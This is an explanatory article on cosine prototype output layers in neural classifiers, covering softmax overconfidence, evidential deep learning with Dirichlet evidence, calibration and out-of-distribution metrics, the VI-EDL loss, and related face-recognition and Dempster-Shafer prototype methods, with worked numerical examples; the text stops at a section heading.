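# Cosine prototype output layers in neural classifiers: bounded evidence, calibration and interpretability

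## What do evidence, calibration and prototype mean in a neural classifier?

A neural classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed number K of classes. Most of the network turns the input into a feature vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. The final step, the output layer, turns that list into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. A cosine prototype layer is an output layer that scores each class only by the angle between the feature vector and a vector that stands for the class. Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning*, built such a layer into a classifier to limit how much support any class can collect. Researchers use several of the terms needed to judge this design in more than one sense.

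### Scores and softmax

The usual output layer is linear. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification*, write it as z = Wh + b. Here h is the feature vector, W holds one row of learned weights w_k for each class, and b holds one learned constant per class, the bias. The same score has a geometric form, which Zhang, Wang and Cui (2026), in *Angular Conditional Distillation*, use to take it apart:

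z_k = ‖w_k‖ × ‖h‖ × cos θ_k + b_k

The double bars mean length, and θ_k is the angle between the feature vector and the weight vector of class k. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A linear score therefore depends on the lengths of both vectors and a constant, as well as on how closely their directions match.

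A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Suppose there are three classes, no biases, and scores of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives the leading class a probability of 0.67. Doubling the length of the feature vector without changing its direction doubles the scores to 4, 2 and 0, which raises that probability to 0.87. At five times the original length, it is 0.99. The confidence rises even though the prediction and the angles between the feature vector and the class weight vectors stay the same.

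Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, proved that multiplying all the scores by a number above 1 keeps the predicted class the same and never lowers its softmax probability. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) similarly shows that, for any weights, softmax uncertainty rises as the feature vector gets shorter.

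Ordinary training also pushes towards longer vectors. The standard penalty, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. Once the network classifies a training example correctly, scaling up its scores lowers the penalty further without improving accuracy. Wei and colleagues tracked the size of the scores while a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The scores grew both for those photographs and for pictures of house numbers from another dataset, SVHN, which the network had never trained on. In one pair of images they show, the network gives both the familiar image and the unfamiliar one a top probability of 1.0.

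### Evidence and the Dirichlet distribution

A second limitation of softmax is that it outputs only proportions. Three probabilities of one third could mean that an image resembles all three classes, or that it resembles none of them. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, showed a consequence of this by rotating a handwritten 1 and feeding it to LeNet, an early image network. LeNet classified the digit as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees, with high softmax probabilities for these wrong answers.

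Their alternative, evidential deep learning (EDL), replaces softmax with a function that outputs a non-negative number e_k for each class. They call this number evidence, meaning the amount of support for the class. Four definitions follow from it:

- α_k = e_k + 1
- S = α_1 + … + α_K, the Dirichlet strength
- expected probability of class k = α_k / S
- evidence uncertainty u = K / S

The alphas are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution. Each draw from it is a list of K probabilities that add up to one. The kth probability averages α_k / S across draws, and when S is larger, the draws vary less around these averages.

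If three classes have evidence (8, 1, 0), the alphas are 9, 2 and 1, so S is 12. The expected probabilities are 9/12, 2/12 and 1/12, or 0.75, 0.17 and 0.08, and u is 3/12, or 0.25. The shares e_k / S, which Sensoy and colleagues call belief masses, always add up to one together with u. Here, 8/12 + 1/12 + 0 + 3/12 = 1. The largest expected probability and u also add up to one in this example, but only by coincidence. With evidence (0, 0, 0), every alpha is 1 and S is 3, so each class has an expected probability of one third and u is 1, its maximum. The Dirichlet distribution is then flat, with every possible list of probabilities equally likely.

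The same value of u represents different amounts of evidence in models with different numbers of classes. In Sensoy and colleagues' ten-class example, it takes 40 units of evidence to bring u down to 0.2. With three classes, it would take 12 units.

The added 1 in α_k keeps u from exceeding 1. *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (Hayta, Laus and colleagues, 2026) shows that an ordinary softmax classifier fits the same scheme if α_k = exp(z_k), without the added 1. The expected probabilities then equal the softmax probabilities, but u = K / S can exceed 1 and loses its usual meaning.

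The evidence e_k is called a count of supporting observations because it changes a Dirichlet distribution in the same way that observations do. Each new observation of class k adds one to α_k, so evidence of 8 has the same effect as eight observations. But a network that processes a single photograph has not made eight observations. It outputs a number that it learned to produce in training, and critics dispute that this number should be read as a count.

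If evidence comes from a linear score, a longer feature vector can inflate it, just as it inflates softmax confidence. Tang and colleagues identify this as a weakness of standard EDL and use a cosine prototype layer as part of their solution.

### Noisy data and missing knowledge

Researchers divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, such as grain from a sensor or disagreement among human annotators about a label. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge in the model. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) traces the distinction to risk analysis and reliability engineering.

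*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) gives an example of each. If you measure a table several times with a ruler, the readings will differ slightly, and further readings will be just as noisy because the noise comes from the act of measuring. A classifier trained on 100 pictures of dogs and one of a cat will fail on many cats, but training it on more cat pictures would help because they would supply the information it lacks.

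A Dirichlet distribution has room for both kinds. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes conflicting evidence as a distribution gathered near the even split, and lack of knowledge as a distribution spread widely over all the possible lists of probabilities. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024) sorts three-class outputs into four cases, by whether one class dominates and by whether the total evidence is large. Small numbers make the cases concrete:

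| Evidence | S | Highest expected probability | u | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 1, 0) | 12 | 0.75 | 0.25 | one class dominates, fairly certain |
| (1, 0, 0) | 4 | 0.50 | 0.75 | one class dominates, uncertain |
| (30, 30, 30) | 93 | 0.33 | 0.03 | balanced, certain |
| (0, 0, 0) | 3 | 0.33 | 1.00 | balanced, uncertain |

The two balanced rows have the same expected probabilities, so only u distinguishes them. The evidence (30, 30, 30) is meant to represent an image with strong signs of all three classes, and (0, 0, 0) an image with signs of none.

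The division into two kinds of uncertainty is less clear than textbooks suggest. Many authors define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) gives a counterexample in which the uncertainty between two outcomes is as large as for a fair coin toss. No amount of data from the setting in which the model operates reduces this uncertainty, but one observation obtained by a different route removes it completely, so it is neither noise nor reducible in the usual sense. It is also unclear whether u, EDL's uncertainty, measures epistemic uncertainty at all. Hayta and colleagues report the objection that u need not vanish even with infinite training data, whereas a Bayesian measure of missing knowledge should.

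### Calibration and unfamiliar inputs

Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki trained 100 classifiers from different random starting weights and gave them all the same picture of a car. The softmax score for the correct class varied widely across the classifiers, so the probability a classifier outputs needs to be checked against results.

Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Confidence here means the highest class probability, which in EDL is the largest α_k / S. If a model is calibrated, about 30% of the predictions it makes with 30% confidence are correct, and likewise at every other level. A model is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy, and underconfident in the opposite case. Valdenegro-Toro considers overconfidence the worse error because it gives a false sense of security.

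Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the comparison into one number. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, usually 15 bins of equal width according to *Beyond ECE* (2026), and averages the gaps between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

where n_m is the number of predictions in bin m and N is the total. Say a classifier makes 100 predictions that fall into two bins. In one bin are 60 predictions with an average confidence of 0.95, of which 54 are correct, for an accuracy of 0.90. The other 40 have an average confidence of 0.70, and 22 are correct, for an accuracy of 0.55. The gaps are 0.05 and 0.15, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.09.

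A classifier with a low ECE can still be inaccurate. A three-class model that returned evidence (0, 0, 0) for every input would always have a confidence of one third. If the classes were equally common, it would be right a third of the time and its ECE would be zero. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki found a worse case in practice. When they did not phase in one of the penalty terms gradually, training inflated the evidence for all classes equally, and accuracy collapsed to chance while ECE looked small. Because the total evidence had become enormous, u would be close to zero, which should indicate near-complete certainty. ECE misses this because it uses only the highest probability and ignores u.

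ECE also describes only the data it is computed on, normally held-out examples of the same kind as the training set. Unfamiliar inputs, meaning those from outside the training distribution (also called out-of-distribution or OOD inputs), need a different test. The tester mixes them with familiar inputs, gives each input an uncertainty score such as u, and checks whether the unfamiliar ones score higher.

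The most common summary is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Paplhám and colleagues explain it as the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. Suppose four familiar images have u values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and three unfamiliar ones have 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The unfamiliar image scores higher in eleven of the twelve possible pairs, so AUROC is 11/12, or about 92%. A perfect detector scores 100%, and an uninformative one scores 50%, as *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) notes.

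FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is instead measured at a single threshold. Wei and colleagues and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, and FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass. Lower is better. Others, such as Paplhám and colleagues, treat unfamiliar inputs as the positives, so a false positive is a familiar input wrongly flagged. FPR95 figures from two papers are comparable only if both use the same convention.

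A detector can look excellent on AUROC and much worse on FPR95. Wei and colleagues tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on house numbers and found an AUROC of 93.5% but an FPR95 of 50.3%. This means that a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar photographs also accepted about half of the house numbers.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is also a narrower task than measuring what a model does not know. Paplhám and colleagues point out that the ideal detection score compares how common an input is outside and inside the familiar distribution, regardless of whether the classifier gets that input right. They ranked fourteen uncertainty methods by detection and by how well each identified avoidable error, and the two rankings were largely different.

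### Prototypes and interpretability

Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) call "prototype" an "overloaded" term in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*. In a cosine prototype layer, it means a learned weight vector. Tang and colleagues give each class one such vector, call it the "semantic anchor" of the class, and train it along with the rest of the network. This definition does not require the vector to resemble any actual input.

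Elsewhere, a class prototype is the mean of the feature vectors of several examples of the class. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) describes a class prototype as either a normalised centroid (the mean, rescaled to a standard length) or a learned embedding. A mean can at least be traced to particular examples, though it may fall where no real example lies.

Li and colleagues use "prototype" to mean something a person could look at, which is very close or identical to a real training example. Their network for handwritten digits had 15 prototypes. One training term pulled each prototype towards at least one encoded training image, and a decoder turned the prototypes back into pictures. Related designs use part prototypes, which represent a piece of an input, such as a patch of an image, and usually have a link to a real training example. Explaining a prediction with "this looks like that"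 requires a visible prototype of this kind, because a learned weight vector provides no picture to point to.

The meaning of "interpretable" also varies. In the weakest sense, it means that a person can read the score. A cosine of 0.9 for "heron" and 0.2 for "stork" is easy to understand, and Valdenegro-Toro suggests that a confidence score alone can serve as a simple explanation.

A stronger sense is faithfulness, meaning that the explanation identifies what actually drove the output. Li and colleagues ask for explanations that are "loyal to what the network actually computes". They distrust explanations that a separate method produces after training, because it may be easy to create several convincing but conflicting explanations of one prediction, none of them correct. An explanation can also be faithful to one step of the computation without explaining the earlier steps. A cosine score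 is part of the output layer's computation, but it doesn't show which parts of the photograph determined the feature vector's direction.

Finally, a score may be interpretable in the sense that it helps someone do a task better, such as noticing when the classifier is wrong. Neither readability nor faithfulness guarantees this, and inspecting the network cannot establish it. That requires an experiment comparing how many of the classifier's mistakes people catch when they see the scores with how many a separate group catches without them.

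## How does a cosine prototype layer turn an input into evidence?

Tang and colleagues' classifier, VI-EDL (variational inference evidential deep learning), differs from standard EDL in two ways. It replaces the last linear layer with a cosine prototype layer, and its training minimises a different loss, which measures how badly the network does on its training examples. The layer uses a fixed formula to convert a feature vector into evidence. Minimising the loss shapes both the feature vectors and the formula's parameters.

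### From feature vector to uncertainty

ResNet-18, the image network that Tang and colleagues use, turns a picture into a feature vector h of 512 numbers. The layer holds one class prototype r_k per class, with as many entries as h, and computes the cosine between the two:

cos(h, r_k) = (h · r_k) / (‖h‖ × ‖r_k‖)

The dot means multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding the results. For a feature vector (3, 4) and a prototype (0, 2), the dot product is 8 and the lengths are 5 and 2, so the cosine is 8 / (5 × 2) = 0.8. If the feature vector doubles to (6, 8), the dot product and the feature vector's length both double, so the cosine stays at 0.8.

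The cosine then becomes evidence:

e_k = Softplus(γ × (cos(h, r_k) − m)), where Softplus(x) = ln(1 + exp(x))

Softplus(x) is close to 0 when x is well below zero and close to x when x is well above zero. Evidence starts to rise around the point where the cosine equals the margin m, and the scale γ sets how steeply it rises. The remaining steps are the same as in standard EDL, with α_k = e_k + 1, a probability of α_k / S for class k, and u = K / S.

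Training adjusts the network's weights, the prototypes, γ and m together. The scalars γ and m are the same for every class. With ten classes and 512-dimensional feature vectors, the layer has 5,120 prototype entries plus γ and m, and no biases.

Suppose there are ten classes, γ is 20 and m is 0.4 (values chosen for illustration). A familiar image has a cosine of 0.9 to one prototype and 0 to the other nine. The leading class gets Softplus(20 × 0.5), or about 10 units of evidence, and each of the others gets Softplus(−8), or 0.0003. S is then about 20, the leading probability is 11/20, or 0.55, and u is 0.50. If the highest cosine is only 0.3, the leading class gets Softplus(−2), or 0.13 units, and u is 0.99. The table shows intermediate cases, with the other nine cosines kept at 0.

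| Best cosine | Evidence for that class | Its probability | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 2.13 | 0.26 | 0.82 |
| 0.7 | 6.00 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 10.00 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

The familiar image's probability is only 0.55 despite the good match because each of the nine other classes still has its added 1, which is a twentieth of the total.

An image between two classes might have a cosine of 0.7 to both of their prototypes and 0 to the rest. Each of the two classes then gets 6 units of evidence and a probability of 0.32, and u is 0.45. This u is lower than the 0.50 for the clear-cut image because the total evidence is larger.

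The margin is a soft threshold. At a cosine of 0.4, the evidence is already ln 2, or about 0.69. Softplus never reaches zero, although Tang and colleagues give zero as the lower end of the evidence's range. The difference is negligible when γ is 20, but when γ is 2, an image at right angles to all ten prototypes would get 0.37 units of evidence for each class, and u would be only 0.73. An unfamiliar image gets almost no evidence only if training has made the layer steep enough and the network places the image far in angle from every prototype. Tang and colleagues write that unfamiliar features will "naturally exhibit low cosine similarity", but that depends on the network, and the formula cannot guarantee it.

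### The original EDL loss

Sensoy and colleagues write the label of a training image as a list y, with 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, and considered three ways of scoring a Dirichlet distribution against it. The first, log S − log α_true, is the negative logarithm of the expected probability of the true class. The second averages the cross-entropy over all the lists of probabilities that the distribution could produce, and the third averages the squared error. They settled on squared error because the other two generated excessively high belief masses and were less stable in practice. With p_k for α_k / S, it works out as

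fit = Σ (y_k − p_k)² + Σ p_k (1 − p_k) / (S + 1)

The first sum measures how far the expected probabilities are from the label. The second is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution, which shrinks as evidence accumulates.

Minimizing this fit term can leave some evidence for wrong classes. Sensoy and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to treat a large circular stroke as evidence for the digit zero. A six can contain the same stroke. If such sixes are rare in the training set, weakening the response to the stroke may increase the loss on zeros more than it reduces the loss on sixes, so the network continues to produce evidence for zero when it sees those sixes.

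To address this, they penalize evidence for wrong classes. To compute the penalty, they reset the true class's alpha to 1 in the predicted Dirichlet distribution, then use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the result is from the flat distribution, in which every alpha is 1. The penalty's weight rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten epochs (passes through the training data), because a full penalty from the start could push the network towards flat distributions for images it has not yet learned to classify.

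Because of the reset, evidence for the true class does not add to the penalty. Suppose the correct class out of ten has 10 units of evidence and one wrong class has 5. The penalty is 2.76, all of it due to the 5 units, and would be the same if the correct class had 1,000. But the fit term keeps falling as the correct class gains evidence. Tang and colleagues argue that this encourages the network to lengthen its feature and weight vectors, which also inflates the evidence for noise.

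### The variational loss

Tang and colleagues derive their replacement from variational inference, a method for approximating a probability distribution that is too hard to compute exactly. They treat an image's true class probabilities as hidden and start from a flat Dirichlet prior over them, in which every alpha is 1. Observations would add to these alphas, so on this account the added 1 in α_k comes from the prior.

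In place of real counts, the network computes e from the image, and the resulting Dirichlet distribution, q, serves as an approximation. For any choice of q, the following inequality holds:

log P(label given image) ≥ average over q of log P(label given class probabilities) − KL(q, prior)

The right-hand side has the name "evidence lower bound", where "evidence" means the probability of the observed label and has nothing to do with e_k. Raising this bound is the aim of training. Tang and colleagues assume that the label equals the class probabilities plus Gaussian noise, which turns the first term on the right into the same squared-error fit that Sensoy and colleagues use. Flipping the signs gives a loss to minimise:

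loss = fit + β × KL(q, prior)

The researchers choose β, the weight of the penalty, before training. The loss matches the bound exactly when β is twice the variance of the assumed noise. The loss therefore differs from the original in its penalty, which covers the true class as well as the others.

The table shows the effect for ten classes when all the evidence goes to the correct one. The original penalty is zero in every row, so the original loss equals the fit term.

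| Evidence for the true class | u | Original EDL loss | KL over all classes | VI-EDL loss, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 2.76 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 5.25 | 0.78 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 19.65 | 1.98 |

The original loss always decreases as evidence increases, while the new one has a minimum, here at about 5 units. The position of this minimum depends heavily on β. By the same formula, it is at about 11 units when β is 0.05 and at only about 0.35 when β is 0.5. With β at 0.5, the output that minimises the loss for a perfectly recognisable image has a u of 0.97. There is some justification for such a high u, since each training image comes with a single label, which ordinary Bayesian updating would count as one observation.

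The choice of β therefore matters, and Tang and colleagues give two different accounts of it. Their set-up section reports 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for BloodMNIST, a collection of blood-cell images, chosen from values between 0.1 and 1. Their sensitivity analysis gives the choices for all experiments as 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.1. If the CIFAR-10 value was 0.5, the loss as printed pushes even familiar photographs towards almost no evidence. Ranking by u could still separate them from unfamiliar ones, but the evidence totals would mean little as counts.

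At each training step, the program draws a batch of 256 labelled images, computes their feature vectors, cosines, evidence and alphas, evaluates the loss, and adjusts all the learned quantities slightly to lower it. The KL term has an extra factor of t/20 in epoch t, capped at 1. The penalty on evidence therefore grows over the first 20 of the 30 epochs, which gives the network time to learn the classes before the penalty reaches full strength.

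The variational derivation gives the loss a clearer rationale, but it distinguishes VI-EDL from its predecessor less than the name suggests. Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026), in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, proved that standard EDL training is also a form of variational inference, for a model in which the label carries an adjusted weight. They argue that standard EDL is still overconfident because it does not separate noise in the data from epistemic uncertainty.

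### What the layer does and what the loss does

Both parts of VI-EDL restrain evidence, but the loss acts only during training and only on training images. If Tang and colleagues had kept a linear evidence layer and changed only the loss, the network would have learned to give moderate evidence to its training images. A later image might still have a feature vector that pointed in a familiar direction but was ten times as long. Its linear score would then be about ten times as large, and the loss could not limit it.

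The layer applies to every input, during training and afterwards. It ignores vector length, and because a cosine cannot exceed 1, no class can get more than the evidence cap, which is about 12 units in the ten-class example. But the cap depends on γ and m, which can change during training. If training used only the fit term, an image with a cosine of 0.9 to its own prototype would always push γ higher. Raising γ from 20 to 200 would increase the image's evidence from 10 to 100 and raise the cap too. The penalty on the true class counteracts this push, so γ can stop growing. Tang and colleagues trained versions with one part removed, and the full model did best.

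### Scale and margin in face recognition

The cosine score and the use of prototypes as sources of evidence both predate 2026. Each has its own literature, which Tang and colleagues do not cite.

Cosine output layers come from face verification, the task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Developers commonly train a network to classify a fixed set of people and then compare new faces by the cosine between their feature vectors. Ordinary softmax training suits this comparison poorly because its scores also depend on vector length. Ranjan, Castillo and Chellappa (2017) therefore gave all feature vectors the same length in *L2-constrained Softmax Loss for Discriminative Face Verification*. *NormFace* presents a version of the softmax loss that optimises cosine similarity directly.

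Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *CosFace*, fixed the lengths of both the feature vectors and the class weight vectors. Their starting point is a softmax over scaled cosines:

p_k = exp(s × cos θ_k) / (exp(s × cos θ_1) + … + exp(s × cos θ_K))

The scale s is necessary because cosines range only from −1 to 1. With ten classes and no scaling, an image that matched its own class perfectly and was at right angles to the rest would get a probability of only 0.23. With a scale of 5, it would get 0.94 (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2019). The same paper, *AdaCos*, shows that a scale can also be too large. At 64, the probability is high even for an image almost at right angles to its class, so the loss barely corrects it. As a guide, the paper proposes a scale of √2 × ln(K − 1) for K classes, which is 3.1 for ten classes and 10.7 for 2,000.

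These values do not carry over to γ, because softmax exponentiates its scores, whereas Softplus leaves large scores almost unchanged. They also observed that, throughout training on faces, the average angle between an image and the classes it did not belong to stayed near 90 degrees. The worked example also assumes 90-degree angles, which is why it sets the other nine cosines to 0.

Wang and colleagues also added a margin, a fixed number m that they subtract from only the true class's cosine during training. Suppose an image has a cosine of 0.6 to its own class and 0.5 to a rival. The image is classified correctly without a margin, but a margin of 0.25 lowers its own class's score to 0.35, below the rival's. Training therefore keeps pulling the image towards its class until its cosine to that class exceeds its cosine to the rival by more than 0.25.

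VI-EDL's m shares its name with CosFace's margin but works differently. The layer subtracts it from every class's score for every input, both during and after training. In a softmax this would have no effect, because subtracting the same number from every score cancels out in the division. It does affect the result in VI-EDL, because the prior contributes a fixed 1 that doesn't change with the evidence. CosFace's margin therefore sets how far the true class must score above the others, while VI-EDL's sets how much similarity a class needs before it gets much evidence, regardless of the other classes' scores.

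Wang and colleagues advise fixing the scale because early in training, when many images still lie closer to a wrong class, a network can lower its loss just by shrinking all the scores, without learning much about angles. Tang and colleagues instead learn the scale, γ, during training. They use a different loss, so the warning may not apply, but it is a reason to check the final value of γ.

### Distance to a prototype as evidence

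The other line of work begins with Thierry Denœux, who built a neural network classifier on Dempster-Shafer theory in the 1990s. This theory distributes one unit of belief, called mass, over sets of possible answers. Mass on the set {heron} supports heron, while mass on the set of all classes expresses ignorance because it favors no particular class. Sensoy and colleagues drew on the same theory for EDL, where u corresponds to the mass on all classes.

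Tong, Xu and Denœux (2021), in *An evidential classifier based on Dempster-Shafer theory and deep learning*, attached Denœux's classifier to a modern image network. Each prototype i contributes one piece of evidence, and its strength depends on the ordinary straight-line distance d_i between the feature vector and the prototype:

s_i = a_i × exp(−(η_i × d_i)²)

The support s_i from prototype i equals a_i, a number between 0 and 1, when the input is at distance zero, and η_i sets how fast the support fades with distance. Each class k receives a share h_ik of s_i, where the shares sum to one, and the remaining 1 − s_i goes to the set of all classes. A prototype far from the input therefore provides almost no evidence about the input's class. Training sets the prototypes, the a_i, the η_i and the shares, so a prototype can belong partly to several classes, and a class can have several prototypes.

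Dempster's rule then combines the evidence by multiplying the masses of different prototypes. It assigns each product to the classes that both masses cover, discards products whose masses have no class in common, and rescales the rest to add up to one. If a heron prototype gives a support of 0.8 and a stork prototype 0.3, heron gets 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, stork gets 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, and 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 stays with the set of all classes, which represents ignorance. The rule discards the contradictory product, 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. After rescaling, the masses are 0.74 for heron, 0.08 for stork and 0.18 for ignorance. Two prototypes of the same class reinforce each other, so two supports of 0.6 for heron combine to 0.84. This doesn't happen in VI-EDL, because each class has a single prototype.

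The design is still in use. Tong, Xu and Denœux (2021), in *Evidential fully convolutional network for semantic segmentation*, applied it to every pixel of an image, and Rabie, Panagamuwa and Kyriakopoulos (2026), in *ELC*, used it to replace the last linear layer of a network that classifies radar pulses. Denoeux (2023), in *Introduction to the evclass package*, notes that ordinary networks with a softmax output, which have no prototypes, also count as evidential classifiers in the Dempster-Shafer sense.

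The layer responds only to angle, although Tang and colleagues describe it as "distance-aware". If every vector had length 1, the squared distance would be 2 − 2 × cos θ, so distance and angle would be equivalent measures. But feature vectors in VI-EDL have no fixed length, so the two measures can disagree completely. The table compares them for two-dimensional vectors, with a = 0.9 and η = 1 in the distance formula and γ = 20 and m = 0.4 in the cosine formula.

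| Prototype | Feature vector | Distance | Distance-based support | Cosine | Cosine-based evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.90 | 1 | 12 |
| (1, 0) | (3, 0) | 2 | 0.02 | 1 | 12 |
| (0.2, 0) | (0, 0.2) | 0.28 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.0003 |

In the second row, the feature vector has moved far out along the prototype's direction. The distance-based layer gives almost no support there, while the cosine layer gives the maximum. Distance-based support approaches zero as a feature vector moves away from all the prototypes in any direction, but cosine-based evidence stays the same as the vector moves along a ray from the origin.

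Whether it is better to ignore a feature vector's length depends on what makes the vector long. Tang and colleagues attribute abnormally large feature values in medical images to variations in cell staining and imaging artefacts. If these are the main cause, ignoring length makes sense. But an abnormal length may also indicate that the image is unlike anything in the training set, and a cosine prototype layer discards this information before it computes any evidence.

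## How tight is the bound on evidence, and what does it guarantee?

As long as γ is positive, the layer's evidence formula rises with the cosine, so the largest and smallest amounts of evidence occur where the cosine is 1 and −1. At a cosine of 1, a class gets the evidence cap:

E = Softplus(γ × (1 − m))

At a cosine of −1, the evidence is at its floor, Softplus(−γ × (1 + m)), which is small but never zero. With the earlier example values of γ = 20 and m = 0.4, the cap is 12.0 and the floor is less than a trillionth. If γ is only 2, the cap is 1.46 and the floor is 0.06.

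The length of the feature vector has no effect on either number. Multiplying h by any positive number c gives

cos(c × h, r_k) = (c × (h · r_k)) / (c × ‖h‖ × ‖r_k‖) = cos(h, r_k)

because c cancels. The evidence for every class therefore stays exactly the same, and so do the probabilities and u. This rules out the inflated confidence that a longer feature vector can cause in a linear layer.

Because the cosine ignores vector length, a very weak response from the network can give a class as much evidence as a strong one, and a slight disturbance can remove nearly all of it. For example, with a prototype (1, 0) and a feature vector (0.01, 0), the cosine is 1, so the class gets all 12 units of evidence. Moving the feature vector by just 0.02, to (−0.01, 0), changes the cosine to −1 and removes practically all of that evidence. The linear score for a weight vector (1, 0) would change by only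 0.02.

A cosine prototype layer discards the length of the feature vector, but a short vector is sometimes a sign that the network is more likely to be wrong. Ranjan and colleagues sorted face images by the length of their feature vectors in a network trained with ordinary softmax. The short vectors tended to come from blurry faces in extreme poses, and the network was worst at matching pairs in which both vectors were short.

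### A cap that training can move

Tang and colleagues describe the layer as "explicitly bounding the maximum amount of generated evidence". This is true of any trained network, since γ and m are then finite. But training sets both values, so nobody knows the cap in advance, and the formula allows it to be 50 or 5,000.

In earlier work on face recognition, Ranjan and colleagues gave all features a common length, which plays the same role as the scale in a cosine softmax, and compared fixed lengths with a learned one. The learned length came out high. They explain that softmax training raises the shared length because it cannot lengthen features individually. On a training set of 13,403 people, the network with the learned length recognised 69.8% of matching pairs at a false-match rate of one in 10,000, against 72.7% to 74.4% for fixed lengths between 16 and 32. On a larger set of 58,207 people,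 the learned length did as well as the best fixed one.

VI-EDL's penalty on the true class may keep γ from growing in the same way, but Tang and colleagues do not report the learned values of γ and m, so the caps in their experiments are unknown. Anyone with a trained network can calculate its cap from these two values. A developer who needs a particular limit could also fix γ and m before training, but might choose them badly.

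### The cost in confidence

A limit on evidence is also a limit on probability. The leading class has its highest possible probability when it gets the full cap E and the other classes get nothing. Its alpha is then E + 1, the other K − 1 alphas are 1, and the total is E + K, so

highest probability = (E + 1) / (E + K)

In practice the positive floor keeps the probability very slightly below this value. Solving for E gives the cap needed to reach a target probability p:

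E = (p × K − 1) / (1 − p)

For p = 0.99 and ten classes, this is 8.9 / 0.01, or 890. For 1,000 classes it is 98,900. The table gives more cases, with a softmax comparison in the last column.

| Classes | Highest probability if the cap is 12 | Cap needed for 0.5 | Cap needed for 0.9 | Cap needed for 0.99 | Softmax scale needed for 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.59 | 8 | 80 | 890 | 6.1 |
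| 100 | 0.12 | 98 | 890 | 9,800 | 9.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 998 | 8,990 | 98,900 | 11.5 |

With a cap of 12 and 1,000 classes, a perfect match gets a probability of 1.3%. The cap does not change the predicted class, which is the one with the highest cosine for any γ and m. But the stated confidence is far too low for any classifier that is usually right. Tang and colleagues report an accuracy of 92.3% on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. For the average confidence to match that accuracy, the cap would have to be at least 107. With a cap of 12, confidence could never exceed 0.59, and the expected calibration error would be at least 0.33. The underconfidence caused by a low cap gets worse as the number of classes grows.

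The softmax column comes from a formula in CosFace. Wang and colleagues give a lower bound on the scale s that a cosine softmax needs if every class is to reach a probability P at its own centre:

s ≥ ((K − 1) / K) × ln((K − 1) × P / (1 − P))

The formula is correct. Suppose the class vectors are spread as evenly as possible and a feature vector lies on one of them. Its cosine is 1 to that class and −1/(K − 1) to each of the others. Substituting these values into the softmax and solving for s gives the formula's right-hand side. No other arrangement lets every class reach P with a smaller scale. For P = 0.99, the bound is 6.11 with ten classes and 11.49 with 1,000.

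The number inside the logarithm is 891 for ten classes, one more than the 890 units of evidence in the table. In both layers, the leading class must outweigh each rival by a factor of 891. Softmax can reach this with a scale of about 6 because it exponentiates its scores, but VI-EDL's evidence grows only linearly with the cosine above the margin, so γ has to be much larger. If m is 0.4, γ would have to be about 1,480. The layer would then be so steep that each increase of 0.01 in the cosine above the margin would add about 15 units of evidence.

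These bounds give only the minimum softmax scale needed. Wang and colleagues used a scale of 64 in their experiments, although their formula gives a minimum of about 14 for the 10,575 people in their smaller training set. Ranjan and colleagues derived a similar bound by assuming that most class centres are at right angles to each other. For 13,403 people and a probability of 0.9, the bound is 11.7, and their network performed poorly at a scale of 8 and well from 16 upwards. For 58,207 people the bound is 13.2, but accuracy improved only once the scale exceeded 30. Their derivation assumes fewer than 1,024 classes, which is twice the number of feature dimensions, but both training sets had far more.

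### A bound of 2.6 trillion

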